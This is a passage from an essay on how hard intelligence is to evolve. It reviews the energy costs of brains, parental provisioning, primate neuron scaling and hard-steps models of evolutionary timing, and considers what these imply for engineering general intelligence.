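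Repeated evolution gives good evidence about the later part of the path and progressively weaker evidence about the earlier part. Complex cognition has evolved from early mammals and birds too often to be a freak event. It has evolved at least twice from the small worm that was our last common ancestor with octopuses. The record of animal brains doesn't show how many planets with life ever evolve an animal like that worm. We have only our own case for the step from complex cognition to human-level intelligence.

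| Trait | Known separate origins | Main dispute | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | One or two; Moroz and Romanova suggest a possible three | Whether comb jelly neurons and ours descend from the same ancestral neurons | Low for any exact number |
| Brains | Simple brains: one or more. Large or complex brains: at least three (vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs) | Whether the ancestor of most bilaterians already had a brain | Low for simple brains; high that complex ones evolved repeatedly |
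| Complex cognition | At least five or six, in primates, elephants, toothed whales, crows, parrots and cephalopods | Whether insects qualify, and how much birds and mammals owe to shared ancestors | High that it evolved several times; moderate for the exact number |
| Human-level intelligence | One | Whether the step is hard or humans pre-empted their rivals | High that only one is known; low for what this implies about difficulty |

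## Why are large, energy-hungry brains rare?

Complex cognition has evolved several times, but most animals still have small brains. One possible reason is that few mutations improve a brain, so evolution rarely finds better ones. Another is that such mutations are common enough but seldom spread, because a larger brain uses so much energy that the animal usually has fewer offspring overall. An engineer with plenty of electricity could avoid the energy problem, but if the first explanation is right, would still have to search for a design that is hard to find.

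Breeding experiments help to separate the two explanations. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues reported in 2013 that they had bred guppies for larger and smaller brains, which would have been impossible if the fish lacked genetic variation in brain size. After two generations, the two lines differed by about 9% in relative brain size. Large-brained females did better in a learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth* (2015), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found no sign that these fish made up for their smaller guts by feeding more eagerly or digesting food better.

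So the guppies already had the variation for somewhat larger brains, and the reduction in offspring suggests why natural selection hadn't favored them. Some wild rodents even seem to have evolved smaller brains. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions at high elevation in cricetid and murid rodents* reports this in mountain populations of two groups of rodents, as we would expect if scarce oxygen or food makes brain tissue harder to support. These changes are small, though, so they don't show that a guppy's descendants could easily evolve a brain like a crow's.

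### When does a larger brain spread?

Imagine a mammal that eats 1,000 kilocalories a day, uses 800 to stay alive and has 200 left for producing young. A mutation gives it another billion neurons, which in a typical mammal use about 6 kilocalories a day. The surplus falls from 200 to 194, so the animal produces 3% fewer young. Suppose the larger brain also takes longer to mature, so that 2% fewer of the young survive to breed. If better decisions increase the number of surviving offspring by a fraction $b$, the mutant's success relative to its neighbours is

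$$w=(1+b)(1-0.03)(1-0.02).$$

The mutation tends to spread if $w$ is above 1, which requires a benefit of more than about 5.2%. All the figures in this example except the 6 kilocalories are invented.

| Situation | Benefit | Energy cost | Developmental cost | Relative success ($w$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable environment | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0.979 | Dies out |
| Changeable environment | 8% | 3% | 2% | 1.027 | Spreads |
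| Changeable environment, half the surplus food | 8% | 6% | 2% | 0.995 | Dies out |
| Stable environment, cheaper neurons and more parental care | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.015 | Spreads |

The mutation adds the same number of neurons in every row. In the first row, its share of the population would halve about every 33 generations while it was rare. In the second, it would spread from one animal in a thousand to half the population in about 260 generations. Large brains could therefore be rare even if mutations for them arose all the time.

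Larger brains often bring benefits. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that larger-brained mammals and birds are better at avoiding predators, and that larger-brained species more often survive when people introduce them to a new region. Yet brain size differs greatly even between groups that seem to face similar mental demands, such as social carnivores and monkeys. The paper infers that costs keep some groups from evolving larger brains. That is reasonable, but a lack of useful mutations in some groups would produce the same pattern, so the case for costs needs more direct evidence.

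### What neurons cost

The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass and uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. In other vertebrates, the brain uses between 2% and 10%. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) tested whether this difference arises because neurons in larger brains each use more energy. The study combined measurements of glucose use in awake mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans with counts of the neurons in their brains.

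The brain's total glucose use varied more than 1,200-fold across the six species, but use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold, and the human figure per neuron was near the middle. Our brains use a lot of energy because they have so many neurons. At the average rate, 86 billion neurons need about 516 kilocalories a day. However, a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses more than ten times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. A billion cortical neurons use about 16 kilocalories a day.

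Bird neurons use much less energy than mammalian neurons, or at least pigeon neurons do. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022), von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues gave pigeons a radioactive form of sugar and used a scanner to measure how much their brains took up. In awake pigeons, each neuron used an average of 1.86 billionths of a micromole of glucose per minute, compared with 5.79 billionths in Herculano-Houzel's mammals. At the pigeon's rate, a brain with as many neurons as ours would need about 166 kilocalories a day.

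Bird neurons are also small, which is why birds can pack them so densely, but size doesn't fully explain why they use so little energy. Onur Güntürkün, one of the researchers, suggests in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) that the birds' higher body temperature and other, unidentified factors may contribute.

A larger brain needs to bring less benefit if its neurons use less energy, which may help to explain how small birds can support so many neurons. The same result gives some support to the idea that good designs are hard for evolution to find. Mammals have existed for about 200 million years, and none of the six mammal species that Herculano-Houzel studied has neurons that use as little energy as a pigeon's, although a large-brained mammal would presumably benefit from such neurons. Perhaps mammals can't easily evolve them from the neurons of their ancestors,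 or perhaps they have a drawback that researchers haven't noticed.

### Did a smaller gut free energy for the human brain?

If brains cost so much, we might expect large-brained mammals to use more energy at rest, but in general they don't. Humans use about as much as a typical mammal of our size. Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, proposed that our ancestors compensated for a larger brain by evolving a smaller gut. Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, gives these figures for a 65-kilogram man:

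| Organ | Share of body mass | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2.0% | 16.1% |
| Heart | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Liver | 2.2% | 18.9% |
| Stomach and intestines | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| Skeletal muscle | 41.5% | 14.9% |

The brain's share here is 14.6 watts, or about 300 kilocalories a day. That is well below Herculano-Houzel's estimate of 516, so the human brain's absolute energy use is less certain than it seems from the usual "20%".

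Aiello argues that only a smaller gut could have freed enough energy for a larger brain. The heart has to be large enough to pump blood around the body, and the kidneys and liver can't shrink much either. Muscle uses so little energy per kilogram that freeing enough would mean replacing 19 kilograms of it with inert tissue. The human gut weighs about 780 grams less than expected for a primate of our size, while the brain weighs about 850 grams more. The two tissues use similar amounts of energy per kilogram, so the smaller gut nearly offsets the brain's extra energy use.

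An animal can manage with a small gut only if its food is easy to digest. Aiello therefore connects the growth of the brain with a better diet, including more meat. *Homo ergaster*, which lived just under two million years ago, had a brain about 70% larger than that of earlier australopithecines, and its narrower abdomen suggests a smaller gut. She calls diet a "prime releaser" rather than necessarily a "prime mover". In the model above, a better diet made a larger brain easier to supply with energy, but something else, such as a more complex social life, may have made the larger brain useful.

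In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested whether other mammals show the same trade-off. Navarrete dissected animals from 100 mammal species and weighed their organs, according to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*. She found no connection between the relative size of the brain and that of the gut or any other organ, but larger-brained species tended to have less body fat. The team suggested that fat and intelligence are alternative ways to survive a food shortage, and that fat takes energy to carry.

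Aiello and Wheeler replied that they had proposed an explanation of human evolution, not a rule for all mammals. But they had also presented a trade-off across 18 primate species as support, and among Navarrete's 23 primates, larger brains went with larger guts. Isler granted that the primate result might be unreliable because some lemurs store fat in unusual places, such as their tails, which could have distorted the body-size estimates. The connection between brain size and fat also disappeared among primates, and humans are much fatter than chimpanzees.

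The trade-off does exist in some other animals, including Kotrschal's guppies and, according to *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika. In general, extra brain tissue needs a source of energy, but the source can differ between lineages. Navarrete suggested that our ancestors combined several sources, including cooking, cooperative foraging, slower growth and efficient walking on two legs.

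*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* (Arold, 2021) argues that there are so many ways to supply a large brain with energy that energy alone can't explain why human intelligence evolved only once. Arold compares the changes needed to support a large brain with those needed for powered flight, which evolved several times. This is a good objection to treating energy as an absolute barrier, but energy can still make large brains uncommon, since a lineage needs both a way to feed the brain and a use for it.

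### The cost of growing up

A young animal has to fuel its brain before that brain is much help in finding food. The animal is also less experienced than an adult, often smaller, and more likely to lose out in competition. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem. A growing brain makes the problem worse because it needs a nearly constant supply of energy, and an interruption usually does lasting damage. Their parental-provisioning hypothesis is that much larger brains could evolve once parents supplied the energy through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food.

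Birds whose chicks hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food grow up to have larger brains for their body size than birds whose chicks can feed themselves almost at once. In a study of 1,176 bird species that van Schaik and colleagues describe, species that fed their young for longer tended to have larger brains. Group size and the duration of social bonds had almost no remaining connection with brain size once the researchers accounted for parental feeding.

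*Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) found that how chicks develop and how a species forages both strongly predict brain size across 1,886 bird species. The effects of social life did not support the popular hypothesis that social complexity is the main reason brains evolved to be larger.

In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) extended the test to 2,580 vertebrate species, using newborn size as a measure of what parents invest before hatching or birth. Among mammals, birds, and sharks and their relatives, species with larger newborns tended to have larger adult brains for a given adult body size. They found no such link among fishes, amphibians and reptiles that abandon their eggs.

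In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, animals with warmer bodies also had larger brains, and warmth and large newborns together had an effect beyond their separate effects. This may be partly because the brain's energy use falls less than the rest of the body's in the cold, so the brain uses a growing share of the animal's energy. Resting metabolic rate had no direct effect in birds or mammals. Most sharks are cold-blooded, but some have brains about as large for their bodies as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves, so warm blood can't be the whole explanation.

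These are correlations, and causation could run both ways, because a larger brain may make an animal a better parent, which then makes it easier to raise young with larger brains. Octopuses, which are invertebrates, evolved large brains even though mothers typically guard their eggs only until around the time they die and the eggs hatch, and the young feed themselves. Parental provisioning seems to make large brains much easier to evolve, at least in vertebrates, but complex cognition doesn't always depend on it.

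### An ordinary primate brain, enlarged

The evidence so far is mostly about what brains cost. Neuron counts provide evidence about how much new design the human brain needed. In primates, the density of neurons falls only slightly as brains get larger, roughly in proportion to brain mass to the power of −0.123. A baboon's 149-gram brain has about 10.9 billion neurons. If we enlarge it along the primate trend to 1,509 grams, the average weight of the four human brains that Herculano-Houzel's team counted, we should expect

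$$10.9\times\left(\frac{1509}{149}\right)^{0.877}\approx 83\text{ billion neurons}.$$

One team counted an average of 86 billion neurons in human brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes in numbers of neurons and average neuronal cell size* reports that these neurons are split between the cortex and the rest of the brain as expected for a primate. The human brain fits the primate pattern but stands out for its total number of neurons.

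Humans fit the primate trend approximately, but the data are too sparse for a precise test, and the human data may have helped to set the trend. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the average of 86 billion neurons comes from only four men. The true average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another team counted an average of 67 billion in five elderly women, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. The formula above predicts about 73 billion for their lighter brains, which is at the top of that range.

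If this is right, evolution could produce a human-sized brain mainly by letting an existing kind of brain grow for longer. Arold writes that in humans, the rapid brain growth of the foetus continues into early infancy. He also cites an experiment in which researchers gave mice a human-like pattern of activity in a single gene, *Pax6*, which produced a primate-like increase in the cells that give rise to neurons.

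But a count of neurons doesn't show how they connect. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*, the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, so some proportions changed as the brain enlarged. The finding also covers only the step from ape to human.

Human intelligence may also have needed an unusual combination of ordinary traits. Tool use, social learning and complex communication all occur in other species, but Arold concedes that nobody can yet estimate the odds of one species acquiring every trait it needs. He suspects instead that human-like intelligence is usually harmful because of the emotional and social problems that come with it. This idea is much more speculative than the explanation based on the brain's energy use, which researchers have measured.

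### Did the dinosaurs hold brains back?

Some old charts of fossil brain size seem to show that intelligence stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and began to increase only when an asteroid impact ended that age 66 million years ago. If so, our evolution may have depended on a disaster severe enough to remove the dinosaurs but mild enough to spare the mammals. Elephants and crows would have benefited from the same luck, so their intelligence would be weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

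The charts use the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain size divided by the brain size we would expect for its body size. EQ is a poor measure of intelligence. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that EQ fails to explain the difference in cognitive ability between capuchin monkeys and gorillas. A lineage's EQ also falls if its bodies grow faster than its brains, even if no animal loses neurons.

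In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Ornella Bertrand and her colleagues used CT scans to measure the space inside fossil skulls. In the roughly ten million years after the dinosaurs disappeared, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell. Later, in the Eocene, several lineages independently evolved much larger brains, especially in regions that process the senses. The team suggests that large bodies were enough while many niches were empty, and that larger brains became worthwhile as competition increased.

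This history fits the idea that larger brains evolve when their benefits outweigh the energy they use. The extinction of the dinosaurs didn't immediately favour intelligence, but more than one lineage evolved larger brains once conditions changed. The extinction may still have been necessary, since large mammals might never have evolved while dinosaurs occupied their niches.

Neuron counts in living animals also contradict complete stagnation. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* finds only four major changes in the number of neurons for a given body size in more than 300 million years of reptile, bird and mammal evolution. They came with the first birds, the first mammals, the primates, and the core land birds, a group that includes crows and parrots. Birds and mammals both appeared long before the impact, so at least two of the four increases happened while dinosaurs were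 alive. Such increases may be rare because they are hard for evolution to find or because they are beneficial only in unusual conditions, but the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Did complex cells need mitochondria?

Energy may also have limited evolution long before there were brains. Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells. These cells contain mitochondria, small structures that descend from bacteria and release energy from food. In *The energetics of genome complexity* (2010), Nick Lane and William Martin argued that complex cells could not have evolved without mitochondria.

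Bacteria that respire produce their usable energy at the cell's outer membrane. If such a cell becomes ten times as wide, its surface grows 100-fold and its volume 1,000-fold, so it has only a tenth as much membrane for each unit of volume. Giant bacteria exist, but they keep thousands of copies of their genome near the membrane, and maintaining those copies uses energy. Mitochondria provide extra membrane inside the cell and need only tiny genomes of their own. Lane and Martin calculated that mitochondria made it possible for a cell to express 200,000 times as many genes. On their account, complex life required one cell to take in another and the partnership to last, which may be very rare.

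Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov disagreed in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017). They found that a cell's energy use rises with its volume along roughly the same trend in bacteria and complex cells, without a jump where mitochondria appear. Complex cells have more energy per gene largely because they are bigger. Natural selection acts on the share of the cell's total energy that a new gene uses, and that share is smaller in any larger cell.

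Lynch and Marinov's reply seriously weakens the claim that complexity was impossible without a jump in energy supply. It doesn't show that complex cells were likely to evolve, or that very large cells could function without internal membranes. Because nearly all animals have mitochondria, neither side's argument can explain why only some have large brains. The dispute is about how many planets with life ever develop animals.

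### What an engineer can change

A human brain runs on roughly 15 to 25 watts. An ape whose brain used twice as much power would have to find hundreds of extra kilocalories every day, including in bad seasons. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a human brain would need 15 to 25 kilowatts, which many companies can afford. To the extent that large brains are rare because they use so much energy, their rarity is little evidence that general intelligence is hard to engineer.

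The same applies to the cost of growing up. Engineers can copy a finished program, so no copy has to survive a vulnerable childhood. If we remove both costs from the first row of the table, a benefit of 3% gives a relative success of 1.03, and a mutation that would have died out now spreads. Engineers can also decide what to reward, but evolution responds to the reward they actually choose. Kotrschal's team selected for brain size and got larger brains. It doesn't follow that selecting for any convenient test score would produce general intelligence. Engineers still have to devise tasks on which broader ability reliably earns a higher score.

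If large brains are rare because good designs are hard to find, electricity and generous rewards help the engineer much less than more trials or a better way to search. The primate evidence is encouraging because it suggests that enlarging a good design can improve it greatly, but somebody has to find a design that scales first. The mitochondrial dispute matters least to the engineer, who doesn't have to build cells. If Lane and Martin are right, their argument mainly lowers our estimate of how often large brains have a chance to evolve.

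## What does the timing of evolution on Earth show about its difficulty?

However hard intelligence is to evolve, we were bound to find that it had evolved on our planet, but it could have done so earlier or later. The Earth has been habitable for roughly 4.4 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion more. People therefore appeared about four fifths of the way through the time available. In 1983, Brandon Carter argued from a similar comparison that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on a planet like ours.

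### Carter's coincidence

Carter compared three lengths of time. The first was the time evolution took to produce people on Earth, nearly 5 billion years counted from the planet's formation. The second was the time available, which he took to be the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. The third, which nobody knew, was the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if it had unlimited time.

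The two known figures differ only by a factor of about two. Carter found this odd, because biological evolution determines one and the physics of the Sun determines the other. He considered three possible values for the unknown average:

- If it is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay.
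- If it is about the same as the Sun's lifetime, two unrelated processes happen to run at the same speed. He thought this implausible without independent evidence.
- If it is much longer, most planets run out of time before anyone evolves. The few that succeed must do so within the time available, and they usually do so fairly late. Their inhabitants see what we see.

Carter chose the third option. He treats us as a random sample of observers, as the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) does. His argument also depends on our starting with no idea of the average time, even to within a factor of a thousand. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, someone who spreads their belief over many orders of magnitude puts little between one and ten billion years, so the middle option starts out improbable. A biologist who had reason to expect an average of a few billion years would have no coincidence to explain.

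### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Carter supposed that evolution had to make several changes in sequence. A hard step is a required change that would be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose a hard step has a small constant chance $\lambda$ of happening each year. The chance that it happens within $t$ years is then about $\lambda t$. For two steps, the chance is about $\lambda_1\lambda_2t^2/2$, where we divide by two because the second step has to come after the first. For $n$ steps it is

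$$P(\text{finished by } t)\approx\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,t^n}{n!}.$$

Now consider only the planets that finish within their habitable lifetime $T$. The share of them that have finished by time $t$ is

$$\frac{P(\text{finished by } t)}{P(\text{finished by } T)}=\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

As long as every step is hard, all the $\lambda$s cancel, so the steps' exact difficulty doesn't affect when successful planets complete them.

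The dates of the individual steps behave like $n$ points dropped at random on a line of length $T$. The points cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, and each piece has an average length of $T/(n+1)$. The last piece is the time left after the final step, so on average it is as long as the gaps between steps. But Carter notes that the random scatter in the dates is at least about as large as the average gap, so the steps on any one planet can look quite irregular.

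### Five locks and one hour

In an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote, Robin Hanson imagines someone picking five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations they have tried. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If the person had unlimited time, you could reasonably guess which lock was which from how long each one took.

Now suppose that everyone has one hour to open all five locks, and you hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example, one successful attempt has times of about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three are similar, even though the hardest of those locks is a hundred times as hard as the easiest. If we replaced one of the hard locks with one that takes a million years on average, its time in successful attempts would still be only 0.2 or 0.3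 hours. The extra difficulty would greatly increase the number of failures, which you never hear about.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) applies this to the origin of life. Life's early appearance on Earth is weak evidence that life begins easily, although many people take it as a sign that it does. Even if the origin of life were the first of seven hard steps in 5.5 billion years, it would occur within the first 0.4 billion years on about 41% of the planets that go on to produce observers.

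### How many hard steps does the date allow?

The gaps between steps don't show how hard each step was, but the time left over is evidence about how many hard steps there were. With 1.1 of 5.5 billion years remaining, $t/T$ is 0.8, so the share of successful planets that finish at least as early as ours is $0.8^n$, where $n$ is the number of hard steps.

| Hard steps ($n$) | Share of successful planets that finish this early | Average time left over (billion years) |
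|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.83 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.10 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.69 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.05 |

The date is most probable with four or five hard steps, but it is still about half as probable with one or twelve. Carter first proposed only one or two steps, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years. When climate models reduced this to about one billion, he raised his estimate to between four and eight.

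His preferred list has six steps: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation. He adds that if life began on Mars and travelled here, only five of them took place on Earth.

The calculation is strong evidence against any theory on which intelligence required a long series of separate improbable steps. If the human brain had needed a hundred such steps, one after another, we should expect to have evolved just before the oceans boiled away. Shulman and Bostrom add that the limit on the number of steps becomes stricter if some involve a fixed delay, such as a wait for oxygen to build up, or if some can happen in any order.

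However, the limit applies to the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step that succeeds on one planet in $10^{1000}$ fits the date almost as well as one that succeeds on one planet in a hundred. The extreme version of Hard Intelligence therefore remains consistent with the date if its improbability is concentrated in a few steps.

### Hard steps since the first neurons

The same model gives a rough idea of how many hard steps happened while animals had nervous systems. Suppose there were seven, and the last was human intelligence, which on this timescale evolved just now. Each of the other six is equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. If nervous systems are 560 million years old, each of these six steps has about a 13% chance of falling within that period.

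| Period before the present | Average number of other hard steps | Chance of none | Chance of one at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years (earliest date for neurons) | 1.4 | 21% | 59% |
| 560 million years (latest date for neurons) | 0.8 | 44% | 83% |
| 6 million years (since the split from chimpanzees) | 0.008 | 99.2% | Practically certain |

The era of animals with neurons probably contains one to three hard steps, counting human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that there has been at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

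These figures support the view that brains were the easier part of the evolution of intelligence. But they are based only on how short the periods were and use no knowledge of brains. They also allow for one hard step at the end, however improbable. The evidence that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain is a better reason to doubt that the last step was so improbable.

### Does a late date mean that intelligence is rare?

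Carter assumed that some steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose four transitions in advance, the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence, and asked how long each one usually takes.

They began with very vague beliefs. The average waiting time for each transition could be as short as a few minutes, roughly the time that fast-growing bacteria take to divide, or as long as $10^{10}$ billion years. They treated every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. For each combination of waiting times, they then calculated

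$$\frac{P(\text{Earth's dates}\mid\text{waiting times})}{P(\text{all transitions happen in time}\mid\text{waiting times})}.$$

The denominator corrects for a selection effect, since no observers evolve on planets that run out of time. If the expected waiting times are far shorter than the gaps on Earth, our dates are extremely improbable. If they are far longer, the numerator and denominator shrink together, and their ratio approaches a constant above zero. The dates can therefore rule out very fast transitions but not very slow ones.

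The next table gives the results for a planet that stays habitable for 5.2 billion years, with life beginning after 0.4 billion. "Success" means that every transition happens in time.

| Transitions | Probability that the chance of success exceeds 1%: before and after using the dates | Probability that it exceeds 1 in $10^{12}$: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42%, then 2.6% | 66%, then 25% |
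| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27%, then 0.22% | 51%, then 5.9% |
| All four | 18%, then 0.03% | 39%, then 1.4% |

The dates make a large difference, but so do the starting beliefs. Before using any dates, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave only an 18% probability that the chance of success with all four transitions was above 1%. Their upper limit on waiting times, $10^{10}$ billion years, also matters a great deal, because the dates can't distinguish a long waiting time from an enormous one. They acknowledge this and calculated how far they would have to lower the limit to change the result. With three transitions, it would have to be about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that the chance of success exceeds 10%. They think a limit that low would be unreasonable.

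They allow for very long waits because some transitions may need a precise combination of many parts. A chain of 300 amino acids, for example, could fold in more than $10^{285}$ ways, so a random search for one particular shape would practically never end. Real proteins usually fold within seconds because evolution has favoured sequences that fold reliably, which could not have happened before life began. This is a fair reason to allow for enormous waits at the origin of life. It is less convincing for later transitions, when natural selection could preserve partial solutions, unless the parts were useless on their own.

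The result also depends on how we reason from our own existence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), their model favours fast transitions that reliably lead to intelligence.

### Perhaps the planet was not ready

Carter rejected a short average time for intelligent life to evolve because he could see no reason for a long delay on Earth. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can easily think of reasons. Their alternative model has no hard steps. In it, each transition was likely once the environment allowed it, and people evolved late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them.

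They try to date when each of these windows opened:

| Transition | Possible requirement | When the Earth first met it |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Liquid water and an end to sterilising impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 billion years ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Seas cooler than about 70°C | Disputed; the early seas may always have been cool enough |
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% of today's oxygen | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
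| Humans | 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, judging by the highest permanent settlements | 420 to 400 million years ago |

On these figures, people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. If Earth became habitable for people 400 million years ago and will stay so for another 1.1 billion years, we appeared about a quarter of the way through that period, and Carter's coincidence largely disappears.

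Carter had considered this kind of objection in 2007. He replied that living things produced the oxygen, so it is not an outside condition like the age of the Sun. Following the palaeontologist William Schopf, he suggested that sexual reproduction led to a greater variety of organisms, and that more carbon was buried in their remains. Buried carbon can't recombine with oxygen, so more oxygen would have stayed in the air. If a hard step caused the rise in oxygen, the delay before that rise was the time it took for the step to occur.

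Mills and colleagues think the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved. Estimates of the delay before oxygen first accumulated range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. They grant that if the rise was improbable, a hard-steps model with geological steps would remain viable, and they say they haven't falsified the older model.

Their model explains the last part of the record better than the middle. Complex cells could have evolved by 2.2 billion years ago at the latest, but the oldest evidence Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for them is less than 1.9 billion years old. A gap of a few hundred million years doesn't seem prompt, although the fossil record may have missed earlier examples. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version of their own model in which two late transitions had to wait for enough oxygen. This change made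 fast transitions more likely, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of success was below 1 in $10^{12}$.

Another possible cause of delay is that asteroid impacts or bursts of radiation from space kept destroying complex life until such catastrophes became less frequent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, doubt this. Radiation from space would mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, so it doesn't explain why complex cells took so long to evolve in the oceans. We might also expect the fossil record to show animals repeatedly evolving larger brains and then being wiped out. Instead, it shows that vertebrates reached land only about 340 million years ago.

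### Hanson's reply

In *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that any one of the transitions might have waited for the right environment, but he objects that Mills and colleagues don't explain the overall pattern. The major transitions are spaced roughly evenly, and the time between them is about the same as the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, but without them, he thinks, the match with the remaining time would be a remarkable coincidence.

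The match seems less remarkable to me than it does to Hanson.

 

Mills and colleagues put the average gap between their five candidate steps at 0.84 billion years and the shortest at 0.5 to 0.6 billion. If five hard steps fell at random in 5.5 billion years, the chance that all four gaps between them would be at least 0.5 billion years is

$$\left(1-\frac{4\times0.5}{5.5}\right)^5\approx10\%.$$

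The candidates are thus somewhat more evenly spaced than the model predicts. This may be because researchers chose them partly for their even spacing, in which case the spacing isn't independent support.

Hanson's other objection is that we see no signs of other civilisations. He estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If evolution had no hard steps, something else must make them this rare. He suggests "try-once" steps, in which a planet settles permanently into a state that may or may not allow civilisation to arise. Mills and colleagues mention such steps in the published version of their paper, but Hanson points out that they also expect signs of technology to be common on old Earth-like planets. In that case, any large barrier to becoming visible from far away would have to lie in our future.

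### Tests on other planets

Mills and colleagues propose to look for evidence that supposedly unique transitions happened more than once, and to establish more exactly what environment each one needed. Telescopes could provide a further test by measuring the atmospheres of Earth-like planets:

| If the hard step is | Astronomers should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life | Few planets with any sign of life |
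| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen, or the build-up of oxygen | Many planets with life but little oxygen, and few with much |
| None of them | Life on most planets, with more oxygen on older ones, and signs of technology on many of the oldest |

An oxygen-rich atmosphere would not show whether a planet had animals with brains. Only signs of technology would directly test the last part of the path to intelligence, so astronomers could confirm most of the model without learning how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

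Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something other than their stars' lifetimes makes planets around red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years, less habitable by a factor of more than 10,000. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps grows as $t^n$, so a planet that stays habitable a hundred times as long is $100^4$, or 100 million, times as likely to complete four. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable as ours, nearly all observers should live there, but we don't. They add that the discovery of easy chemical or biological routes through the supposed hard steps would count against their model.

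### What timing cannot detect

A transition can be very improbable and still happen quickly on every planet that has observers. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of early nervous systems. Suppose some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on almost every planet with animals, but only one kind in a billion can develop into a human-level brain. Whichever kind evolves first fills all the niches and blocks the rest. Intelligence is then a billion times rarer than if every kind could develop that far, but it evolves just as quickly on the few planets that got the right kind. Their inhabitants see that nervous systems evolved quickly and may conclude that this step was easy.

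Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled a hard step in evolution that a dead end can block by happening first. Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion years, and the step takes a thousand times that long on average, while the dead end takes a hundredth of that time. The step happens first in about one in 100,000 attempts, and when it does, it happens early, after about 55 million years on average. A dead end has less effect if a later catastrophe can clear it away, because the step then has another chance to occur.

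Catastrophes can also lead us to undercount hard steps if they undo the steps themselves. A lineage with a fragile new trait must reach a more resilient state before the next disaster, so on successful planets several hard steps may happen in quick succession. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found that about five such catastrophes per planetary lifetime had only a small effect, but that a hundred, or one every 55 million years, produced tight clusters of hard steps. If complex animals are easier to wipe out than simple ones, hard steps should also come faster towards the present, and the estimate of one to three hard steps since the first neurons could be too low.

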